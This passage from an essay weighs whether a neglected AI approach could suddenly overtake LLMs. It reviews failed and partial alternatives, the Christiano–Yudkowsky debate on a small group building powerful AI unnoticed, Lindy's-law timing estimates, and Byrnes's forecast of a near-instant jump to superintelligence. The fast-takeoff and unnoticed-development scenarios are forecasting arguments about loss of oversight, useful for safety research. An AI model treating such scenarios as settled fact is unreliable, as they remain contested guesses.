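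Even the 22 million papers leave out many failures, because Ke and colleagues included only papers with at least one citation. The full database held 35.2 million papers, and the other 12.8 million, more than a third, had never been cited by the time of the study. A researcher who looks only at papers that eventually gained attention will miss them.

These rates don't carry over directly to AI approaches. An approach consists of thousands of papers, and most papers are small contributions that nobody expects to change a field. Citation counts can also understate how much people use an idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, one of the highest-scoring, introduced what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarizing data with many variables. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for decades by then, usually without citing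 Pearson.

Among the top 1,000 papers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field, a finding that does fit the history of AI rather well. An idea is often neglected until people with a different problem or different tools find a use for it.

### Why one success is weak evidence

People who worry about neglected approaches talk about neural networks because neural networks succeeded. This is selection bias, and it makes the example less informative than it looks about how often neglected work pays off.

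Suppose 50 sidelined approaches each have the same independent chance of success, either 2% or 10%. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, at the lower rate and 1 − 0.90⁵⁰, or 99%, at the higher rate. Learning only that some approach succeeded therefore favours the higher rate by 99 to 64, about 1.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 61%.

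If someone had instead picked one approach in advance and it had succeeded, the probability that the success rate is 10% rather than 2% would rise from 50% to 83%, because that success is five times as likely at the higher rate.

Hinton's decades of support for neural networks don't justify the stronger reading, because almost every sidelined approach has somebody who backs it for decades. If we remember Hinton because he was right, his early choice doesn't remove the bias. The 5 to 1 figure applies only if we would have been following neural networks whatever became of them.

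The fate of the other 49 approaches matters more than the one success. If exactly one approach succeeded, the evidence instead favours the lower rate by 13 to 1, because the chance of that result is 37% at the lower rate and about 3% at the higher one. The same success can therefore be mild evidence that sidelined approaches do well or strong evidence that they do badly, depending on what happened to the others, which accounts of the success rarely mention.

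### What became of the others

A fair test of how often neglected approaches pay off would use a list that somebody drew up decades ago, before the results were known. No such list seems to exist for AI. The six approaches below are a biased sample because they are all well known, and any approach that vanished completely is missing. An approach counts here as a success if it did something valuable that its rivals could not, and as a failure if it had the time and resources its supporters asked for and still did not achieve this.

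Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as rules, is the clearest failure, and lack of money does not explain it. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, says $100 million of research money went into it over its first decade, ten times what CIFAR gave Hinton's programme over a similar period. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, for some 30 million statements about the world. Lenat predicted that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would begin to learn on its own by reading text and running experiments. This never happened, though he repeatedly said it was near.

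Cyc still has defenders. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argued that LLMs produce plausible answers that may be false, whereas a user can check every step of Cyc's reasoning and where each fact came from. They proposed combining the two. After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023* that he did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a replacement for LLMs, but thought its goal of getting machines to reason about common sense still had to be met. This supports the goal, and perhaps some of the methods, but it does not make Cyc's own record a success.

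Evolutionary methods work by making many variations of something, keeping the best, and repeating. It is much harder to judge whether they have paid off, because they have succeeded mainly as parts of systems built on neural networks.

One branch, evolution strategies, offers a good recent example of experts being too pessimistic. After basic training, developers usually improve an LLM by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Evolution strategies had roughly matched reinforcement learning on networks with a few million weights, but researchers assumed that random changes would be hopeless with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it anyway. Their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds small random changes to all the weights of each copy, and tests the copies on a task. It then shifts the original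 towards the changes that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

In this formula, θ stands for all the model's weights, N is the number of copies, εₙ is the random change to copy n, Zₙ measures how far that copy scored above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. The method needs no backpropagation.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tried. A small Qwen model with 3 billion weights got 10% correct before training, 32.5% after the best reinforcement learning method, and 60.5% after evolution strategies. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on far smaller networks, so it is rather striking that 30 were enough.

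This supports the idea that a field can drop a method for a plausible but wrong reason. But the largest model had only 8 billion weights, Countdown is a narrow task, and every model had already gained most of its abilities through backpropagation. Qiu and colleagues found a better way to finish training a neural network, not an alternative to neural networks.

Another branch evolves computer programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an LLM rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes new mathematical constructions that AlphaEvolve found this way. Evolution has produced useful results here, though with an LLM supplying the variations.

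It isn't clear how much of the success of evolutionary coding agents is due to evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. About 30% of the lines of code added during the search were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numbers in the program, although changes to its structure were more likely to improve the score. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the effort went into branches that led nowhere. The paper also cites work in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones.

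Program synthesis, getting a computer to write a program from examples or a description of what it should do, overlaps with this. Its goal has largely been met, since people now get working programs from LLMs every day. The older symbolic version, which uses rules to search through possible programs, has done less well.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested how far the symbolic version can go without a neural network. Its program, AlexNot, solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. When combined with the neural network system that had won the previous year's contest, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

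The low cost is remarkable, but the leading LLMs have come close to solving the whole benchmark. Low cost will help a neglected approach overtake them only if its score rises with more spending. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic methods can add something to neural ones. They do not claim that it shows its score would rise this way, and they say that the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI.

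The remaining three cannot be scored yet, at least not with much confidence.

Hierarchical temporal memory is the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins's attempt to copy how the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns. It dates from the 2000s and has not displaced neural networks at any major task, so the original version looks more like a failure than a success. But the work continues in a successor system called Monty, which recognizes an object by moving a sensor over it and storing what it finds at each location. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation".

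*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty can recognize objects with less computation than some neural networks, especially if it chooses efficiently where to look next. When Monty learns, it changes only its stored information about the place it is sensing, whereas backpropagation adjusts weights throughout a network. Recognizing objects is a long way from general intelligence, and the developers describe the project as a long-term effort. Calling it a failure now would repeat the mistake of judging an approach by its first small machines, but its supporters can't yet point to a payoff.

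OpenCog, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel launched in 2008, is meant to reach AGI by having several methods, including logic and evolutionary search, work on a shared store of knowledge. The original software did not reach AGI. Goertzel and his collaborators have since redesigned it under the name Hyperon, which has had too little independent testing to show whether it does better.

Neuromorphic computing builds chips whose parts communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do, mostly in the hope of using much less energy. Hooker lists it among the research directions that struggle to attract commercial funding. It is unusual in this group because it tries to change the hardware that other approaches depend on. A neuromorphic chip has to compete with GPUs that have had decades of investment, running software written for GPUs. A poor result so far could mean that the idea is bad or that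 it has lost the hardware lottery, and there is no good way to tell which.

That leaves one clear failure, two approaches that have paid off mainly in combination with neural networks, and three open cases. Under the rates used earlier, a single failure is only about 1.1 times as likely if 2% of neglected approaches succeed as if 10% do (0.98 against 0.90). Even if all six had clearly failed, the odds would shift by only 1.7 to 1. Estimating how often sidelined approaches succeed would require a much longer list, including the ones that hardly anybody remembers.

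## Whether a far better approach could stay unfound in a crowded field

The history of sidelined approaches is too patchy to show how often they succeed. Another way to judge whether a far better approach exists is to ask why nobody has found it yet. In 1975, neural networks had very few supporters and hardly any money. AI now attracts huge sums and many clever people, and anyone who found a much better method could become extremely rich. If such a method exists, someone should have found it by now.

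Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed this objection in a long written debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano started from two beliefs about technology. The first is that when solving a problem would bring large returns, many people work on it, often by different routes. The second is that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. The more people have searched an area, the more work it usually takes to do much better there.

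The claim that a small group could build powerful AI unnoticed is harder to defend whether or not the value of its approach is obvious to others. If it is obvious, the group will have plenty of competitors, and even if the group has the idea to itself, it will probably still need a long period of development, during which others can catch on. Christiano pointed to solar panels, batteries and semiconductors, which have mostly improved in many modest steps.

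He put the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario at 10–20%, and thought small groups with unexpected methods were responsible for only a small share of technological progress.

### The Wright brothers

In December 1903 the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers from Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane. They seem to be a good example of a small group making a major advance before anyone else.

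Christiano answered that the Wright brothers had little competition because early aircraft were worth very little. The Wright Flyer needed much improvement before it mattered, and an industry grew up as that happened.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, described the disagreement in terms of secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's word for important truths that few people know and that give those who know them an advantage. Bensinger took Yudkowsky to believe that the Wrights had a secret. He thought Christiano might say that many people knew roughly how to build an aeroplane, and that the Wrights just cared about flying more than about money. Or Christiano might say that the Wrights did have secrets, but ones that other people had sensibly decided were not worth the effort of finding. Christiano replied that the Wrights "knew a bit of stuff", but that making something valuable generally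 takes a lot of stuff.

The history gives some support to both sides. In the Wrights' case, knowledge mattered more than money. They tested wings in a small wind tunnel, discovered that an accepted figure for calculating lift was wrong, and worked out how to steer. Their rival Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had $50,000 from the US War Department, but his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

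But the first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the US Army did not receive a plane from the Wrights until 1909. Langley's grant was also tiny compared with AI funding today. The Wrights show that a small group can be first when few others are trying, which Christiano never disputed.

### Which field has to be crowded?

One reader of the debate objected that Christiano's rule depends on where you draw the boundaries of a field. Hardly anyone was working on aeroplanes in 1903, but quite a few people were building balloons and airships, so flight as a whole was fairly crowded. If someone built AGI by an obscure method, a defender of the rule could say that AI was crowded but the method was a separate field with almost nobody in it, which would make the rule impossible to disprove.

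The choice of boundary greatly affects how much we should learn from a failed search. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a far better approach exists, and that every 1,000 researcher-years spent in the right area have a 10% chance of finding it if it does. If researchers have spent 20,000 years searching, all in the right area, the chance that they would have missed it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that it exists from 50% to about 11%. But if only 1% of those years, or 200, were spent in the right area, the chance of missing it is 98%, and the probability that it exists stays close to 50%.

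These numbers are invented, but a million people's work on improving LLMs would still be poor evidence about a method that none of them has tried.

Yudkowsky tried to test Christiano's view on EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Gwern estimated that an efficient version of MuZero, an earlier program by DeepMind, would have needed about four times as much data to do as well. EfficientZero looked like a large improvement that a leading laboratory had missed.

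Christiano was not very impressed. He guessed that performance on this test had already been improving by factors of two to four a year, that few people were working on it, and that it had almost no economic value. Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view assumed that the research leading to AGI would be in the mainstream rather than in a little-studied area like this one. Christiano agreed that it did, and said he expected any method close to transforming the world to have attracted more work beforehand than language models had in 2021.

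That largely answers the complaint about boundaries, because it lets us count the people and money behind the method itself before it succeeds. If a cheap, little-known method suddenly became essential to an important application, that would be evidence against Christiano's view. LLMs have fitted his expectation so far, since investment in them grew enormously before they became as capable as they are now. But they were already mainstream in 2021, so their success is weak evidence about neglected corners of the field.

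### Secrets and base rates

Yudkowsky accepted that inventions often take a lot of work. But he thought Christiano also had to assume that AGI would cost a vast amount, that several parties would invest heavily before anyone reached it, and that their spending would bring large benefits along the way. Yudkowsky thought a project might need 20 people, or even 200, but that groups of core researchers often don't work well beyond about 50. He also thought there isn't always an earlier product that does much of the same job.

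He also doubted that a crowded field guarantees close competitors. He had heard second-hand that Steve Jobs searched hard for a successor 90% as good as himself and couldn't find one, even with Apple's money. He argued that if billions of people include nobody that close to Jobs, there is no reason to expect a much smaller number of AI projects to include a close rival to the best one. Christiano thought the history of AI was a much better guide to AI than the history of Apple.

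Bensinger raised a more basic objection, that even in a perfectly efficient market, undiscovered facts can overturn people's expectations. Suppose someone in 1800 learned that totally new physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. They would have no good reason to be confident that a government, and not a lone scientist, would build the first one. Nuclear weapons did turn out to need rare materials and a giant industrial project, but this was because of the physics, and nobody could have worked it out from how competitive the gunpowder trade was.

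Bensinger would have understood someone who gave Yudkowsky's scenario a 25% chance, but he was puzzled by the idea that competition in AI research could by itself lower the chance of AGI coming out of nowhere to something like 5%.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, defended that sort of reasoning. If one in 20 past technologies made a sudden jump, he would start with a 5% chance for the next one and then adjust for what he learned about it. He compared this to judging a randomly generated claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people who knew nothing about Alice would say it was unlikely, but they would think it much more likely if they learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

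Shah thought news that a bomb used entirely new physics would be like hearing about the haunted house. He saw nothing comparable in AI, because he didn't think the human brain was fundamentally different from the neural networks of the time.

A starting probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that was ten times as likely if a jump was coming as if one wasn't would raise the odds to 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. People who agree to start from base rates can therefore still reach very different estimates if they disagree about whether such evidence exists.

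Bensinger saw little point in consulting the history of steam engines and telescopes, because human intelligence had already transformed the world once. To him, this was like walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. But Shah questioned whether the first AGI would be a new kind of thing or just a better version of existing AI. The human example can't settle that without some account of how brains differ from neural networks.

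### The brain as proof that another method exists

Byrnes's 2025 essay explains how a far better approach could stay unfound. The brain's cortex consists of around 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes takes the cortex to be more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. A complete and correct theory would let programmers write a simulation that could see, talk and do science, but existing simulations fall far short of this.

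We therefore know that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists, but nobody has worked out what it is. Byrnes calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks LLMs lack it. In his view, developers are making up for its absence with vast amounts of computing power and labour, and would need far less of both if they had it.

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible without training on the whole internet. It is much less certain that the method behind it is simple. Byrnes argues that it is, because the algorithm must fit in the human genome and because evolution changed rather little between chimpanzees and people who could invent farming and rockets.

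The genome sets a fairly loose limit on the length of an algorithm it could encode. It has about 3 billion letters, each carrying 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. It should be compared with the program that trains an LLM rather than with the LLM's weights, because the weights result from training, as a person's memories result from living. A programmer can write a basic version of that program in a few hundred lines, so an algorithm that fits in the genome could be thousands of times longer than the one behind LLMs.

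Several of Byrnes's readers made related objections. One found it odd to infer a core simpler than an LLM from brains that are messier than LLMs. Another suggested that the brain may assemble parts of its algorithm as it develops, in which case the genes would not fully specify them.

Others questioned whether the cortex is so different. One reader cited Beren Millidge, who has worked on both brains and neural networks, as saying that machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that LLMs lack something like the deeper parts of the brain. In that case AGI might be an LLM with some additions, and the brain's existence would be no reason to expect an entirely new approach.

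Attempts to replace the transformer also provide some evidence. A standard transformer compares each word in a text with the words before it, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Designs such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM process the text in order and keep a running summary, which avoids that increase. They perform about as well as transformers. One of Byrnes's critics concluded that all these designs face the same bottleneck and that most progress comes from making models bigger.

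A defender of Byrnes replied that the bottleneck could lie in the approach these designs share. They all learn by backpropagation, usually from the same sort of text. Their similar results are a reason not to expect a far better method among close relatives of the transformer, but they provide little evidence about methods that learn in some other way.

Neuroscience is an old field that has not found the brain's algorithm, and one reader took this as a reason not to expect a breakthrough in the next five or ten years. Another reader answered that experiments on the right scale had only just become affordable. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and that much computation cost around $200,000 in 2025. If a brain-like method shows its strength only at that scale, hardly anyone could have tested one properly before. This is a fair point, though it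 again attributes the lack of a breakthrough to hardware.

### Suitcases, bats and Bitcoin

Byrnes concedes that people rarely make a sudden breakthrough in a valuable technology that they could have made many years earlier. His examples are meant to show that it does happen.

The wheeled suitcase is the simplest example of an overlooked idea. People had wheels and luggage long before an American luggage executive patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972. The torpedo bat, which moves some of the wood to where a player usually hits the ball, is an example from a competitive business. Baseball teams have a lot of money and every reason to want more hits, yet they overlooked a simple change. But neither invention gave anyone an overwhelming advantage, and others could copy both as soon as they saw them.

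Bitcoin is a better example because it became very valuable and its main ingredients had been available for years before it started. It was worth nothing when it started in January 2009 and reached a total value of $1 trillion in 2021, so people had about 12 years to notice it. This fits Christiano's belief that big effects take time at least as well as it fits Byrnes's belief in overlooked ideas.

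Byrnes also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades, he says, until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. This example is closer to what he expects in AI, because the missing piece was a way of thinking rather than a gadget.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics offers a clearer test of whether a short answer can go unfound despite a long search. In 2025 Byrnes used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved even though a $1 million prize had been on offer for years. Byrnes argued that the proof needn't be extraordinarily complicated, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find.

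In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

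A proof in Lean is much longer than one written for people, and this one shrank by a factor of more than 200 in under a week, so it isn't yet clear how long the argument really is. Still, the problem now looks more like one that needed a lot of work than one with a neat answer that everyone had missed.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions made of polynomials that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first one. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the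 Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

The invariant subspace problem also had a short solution. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as spinning a globe keeps its axis in place. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample, which shows that the answer is no, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

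So able people can miss short answers for generations. This is good evidence for part of what Byrnes says, and better evidence than the suitcase example, because mathematicians had been deliberately searching for these answers.

The mathematical cases are weaker evidence about AI. Far fewer people worked on these problems than work on AI, and they were not competing for billions of dollars. A counterexample also settles a question as soon as someone finds it, whereas a new learning method may need years of engineering. The mathematical cases therefore test Christiano's claim about searchers only loosely, and they do not test his claim about further work.

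The three results also suggest that AI might find a hidden idea, since AI found or helped to find all of them. In 2025 Byrnes expected LLMs to remain useful research tools, like search engines or software libraries, and doubted that they would discover the next approach themselves. The invariant subspace paper makes that view harder to maintain, since an AI model found the argument and people then confirmed it.

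Byrnes's second answer was that he didn't much care who discovered the approach, because his concern was what would happen afterwards. But who discovers it matters a lot for the idea that a small group could do so unnoticed. The model that found the invariant subspace argument was internal to Anthropic, and outsiders couldn't use it. If a better learning algorithm is a similar discovery, short and hard to guess, the incumbents may have the best tools for finding it. They would still have to run experiments, because nobody can prove on paper that an algorithm will become intelligent.

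The same results make 50 years of failed human searches less reassuring, because those failures may not be a good guide to what people and AI will find in the next five. Byrnes imagined an opponent saying that companies would surely have solved the Riemann hypothesis if they had spent billions on it, and replied that maybe they would have. Companies then spent billions on AI, and one of them used AI to solve the problem.

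### Are today's alternatives neglected?

Economists have given reasons to doubt Christiano's assumption that a big prize would attract people who tried many different routes. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews a model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the leading technology and maintaining a weaker alternative. They mostly choose the leading technology, even when society would benefit from keeping both, because someone who preserves an alternative gets only a small part of the benefit if it is ever needed. As a result, competition can draw researchers into one part of a field and leave the rest nearly empty.

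Klinger and colleagues also tried to measure whether this was happening in AI. They sorted the papers in a large online archive by topic and calculated how diverse the topics were. Diversity had stagnated in the years before the study. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on the kinds of deep learning that needed the most data and computing power.

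In a growing field, the number of people doing unusual work can grow even if their share stays the same. If the number of researchers rises from 10,000 to 100,000 and 2% of them always work on something unusual, that 2% grows from 200 people to 2,000. Whether somebody will find an approach depends more on this total than on the share, though the share matters for whether the approach is neglected relative to its rivals.

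The study also came out before ChatGPT, so it is out of date. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has complained that LLMs then "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He blames OpenAI for delaying progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because the leading labs stopped publishing their research. This is one critic's opinion, but it is the sort of effect one would expect from Acemoglu's model.

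Most researchers surveyed, however, did not think the leading approach was enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, 67% of whom worked in universities and 19% in companies. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to Scientific American, most also said that reaching human-level intelligence would require a large component of symbolic AI.

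These figures may be biased, because respondents could choose which parts of the survey to answer, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. AAAI (2025) warns of this bias in its chapter on embodied AI, meaning AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Only 31% of respondents answered that part, and three quarters of them considered embodiment important for the future of AI. University researchers may also have reason to hope that success won't depend on computers they can't afford. And the opinions date from early 2025, before a great deal of progress, including the mathematical results of 2026.

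Even so, the survey fits poorly with the premise that experts dismiss everything except LLMs. Most of the 2025 respondents thought the leading approach would fall short, so they were open to alternatives, at least in principle. In the 1970s, by contrast, most of the field thought neural networks were a mistake.

Which alternatives did they have in mind? Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, drew up a list of six after discussions with AI researchers:

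- neurosymbolic AI
- neuromorphic AI
- embodied AI
- multi-agent AI, in which several specialized programs cooperate
- human-centred AI, designed from the start to work with people
- quantum AI

They chose these as possible directions, without claiming that any was likely to win. They warn that the successor to a dominant approach is often obvious only in retrospect. The people who make an approach dominant naturally talk about what it can do, so its limits become clear later, and researchers are too busy using it to ask what comes next.

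All six approaches are already known, and LLM developers have adopted one of them. Jensen and colleagues contrasted multi-agent AI with single LLMs, and gave the example of a team with a planner, a coder and a critic. Developers now build such teams out of LLMs. Neuromorphic computing is a better example of a sidelined approach. Research on it is still sparse after several decades, and young researchers may avoid it because it requires knowledge of many subjects.

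Investors have also started to fund alternatives to the prevailing approach. Yann LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is one of the best funded, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. AMI is building world models, which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. LeCun's design predicts a simplified description of what comes next rather than every detail, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

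AMI was looking for €500 million before it started operating. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors that included Nvidia and Samsung, according to *杨立昆*, a page on LeCun from the Chinese technology site DoNews. The $1.03 billion is about 100 times what CIFAR gave Hinton's programme over ten years, before adjusting for inflation.

Other companies have had similar success on a smaller scale. Odyssey, which also works on simulating the physical world, raised €267 million from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations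 in language models.

Noeri, a company founded by two Stanford professors, has $110 million to pursue a different approach. Clark explains in *Import AI 482* that the company wants to replace one giant model with many small ones that specialize and keep learning after release. Most AI models learn very little after their developers finish training them.

These sums are small beside what the incumbents spend on LLMs, and the companies could still be neglected relative to their prospects. But they are not sidelined the way neural networks were in the 1970s. Investors are funding speculative alternatives well before any payoff, much as Christiano expected.

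The money has mostly gone to famous people, though, and to projects that still use neural networks. LeCun, for example, has a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Somebody with a strange learning algorithm, a toy demonstration and no reputation would find it much harder to raise a billion dollars. Byrnes expects the important work to come from people like that, and we can't work out how many of them there are from funding rounds.

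## How soon and how suddenly a new approach could overtake the old one

If a far better approach exists, it matters a lot whether someone finds it in three years or thirty, and how much warning everyone else gets before it overtakes LLMs. There is little direct evidence on either point. The best-known estimate of the timing, by Scott Alexander, relies only on the date of the last comparable advance.

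### Alexander's estimate

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He estimates a median wait of nine more years for another advance of that size, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates a median wait of sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

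These figures come from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander explains it with a geyser. A visitor who knows only that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized the formula behind this, which Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, examines. The chance that something will last at least another Y times its present age is

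P = 1/(1 + Y)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the wait will last at least nine more years (Y = 1). It gives a 75% chance that the wait will last at least three more years (Y = 1/3), which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner. It also gives a 95% chance that the wait will end between 12 weeks and 351 years from now. This range is wide because the formula uses so little information.

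Caves, a physicist, thinks Gott applied his formula far too freely. Gott assumed that we are equally likely to be observing any moment in a thing's lifetime. Caves shows that this assumption only helps someone who doesn't know the thing's age. Once you know the age, the answer depends on what you already believed about how long such things last. If S(t) is the chance of lasting at least t years, the chance that something already t years old will last at least another Yt years is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t). This equals Gott's formula, 1/(1 + Y), only if S(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age. Caves concludes that the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

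One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning it by 2005, while treating them as one of 30 equally good teams gave 26%. They won in 2005. One result proves very little, but the second method at least uses something we know about baseball.

Alexander's own list of landmarks suggests a time scale for AI. If we date the first neural networks to 1957, the first four landmarks fall in 1957, 1967, 2010 and 2017, an average of 20 years apart. If such advances come at random at that rate, then however long it has been since the last one, the median wait for the next is about 14 years, and the chance of one within three years is 14%. These estimates are unreliable because they rest on only three gaps, one of which lasted 43 years.

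The answer also changes if we measure research effort instead of calendar time. If the number of AI researchers has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, they will match the last nine years' work in a little over three years, which becomes the new median wait. But progress may also slow as the easy ideas run out. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, but that AI research is now growing so fast that Lindy's law gives something more like an upper limit on the wait.

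Even the phrase "about as long again" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the average wait or the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a version of the law in which the average remaining lifetime is a fixed multiple of the present age. If that multiple is one, the average remaining wait after nine years is another nine years, but the median is only 3.7, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

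Alexander's estimate works well as a reply to people who assume that AGI must be far away because it needs a new approach. They would need a reason to expect a long wait, and he shows that ignorance isn't one. The estimate is much weaker as a forecast, partly because the next advance of that size might be another improvement within neural networks, as the transformer was, and might not lead to AGI.

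The estimate is also for the date of the invention, and ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and a leading lab could now give a promising new idea enormous amounts of compute almost immediately. If so, the next advance could have large effects much faster than the last one did.

### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes expects something much more abrupt. He thinks a brain-like learning method will look irrelevant for a long time and then turn into superintelligence with very little further effort. His 2025 essay gives rough numbers:

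- Once the method is clearly relevant to AGI, it will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, which he says puts the work at millions of person-years.
- The time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence will be two years at most and possibly zero. In the fastest case, a single training run passes both points, perhaps within a week.
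- Something like one consumer gaming GPU will be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He expects training to need a thousand times less compute than developers used for LLMs in 2022.

Byrnes presents these as guesses, and the claim about the GPU is the hardest to accept. A fast gaming GPU performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so it would need about 95 years to match the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that one of his readers estimated for a human lifetime. Another reader pointed out that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. Byrnes could still be right if intelligence doesn't need most of that activity and storage, but then the new method would have to use hardware far more efficiently than the brain appears to.

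Byrnes's case for a sudden jump starts from how LLMs learn and doesn't depend on that exact figure. LLMs become useful early because they pick up knowledge from human text, so even a mediocre one can reproduce a sensible answer that somebody once wrote. He thinks this also limits them, because it's unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know.

A brain-like system would learn differently from LLMs. When people hear a sentence they don't understand, they usually say "huh?" rather than start repeating it in similar situations. An early version would therefore have to work out language and much else for itself. Until then, LLMs would be better at everything it could do, so it would attract little attention and make little money. By the time it could do something new, Byrnes argues, it would already have nearly everything it needed for superintelligence. Developers could then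 give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that shared what they learned.

He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it much better than any human.

Byrnes also challenges people who expect slower progress to say what would cause the delay. He can't think of an obstacle that researchers wouldn't hit while building an impressive system but that would still keep them from building a superintelligent one after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find help in some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

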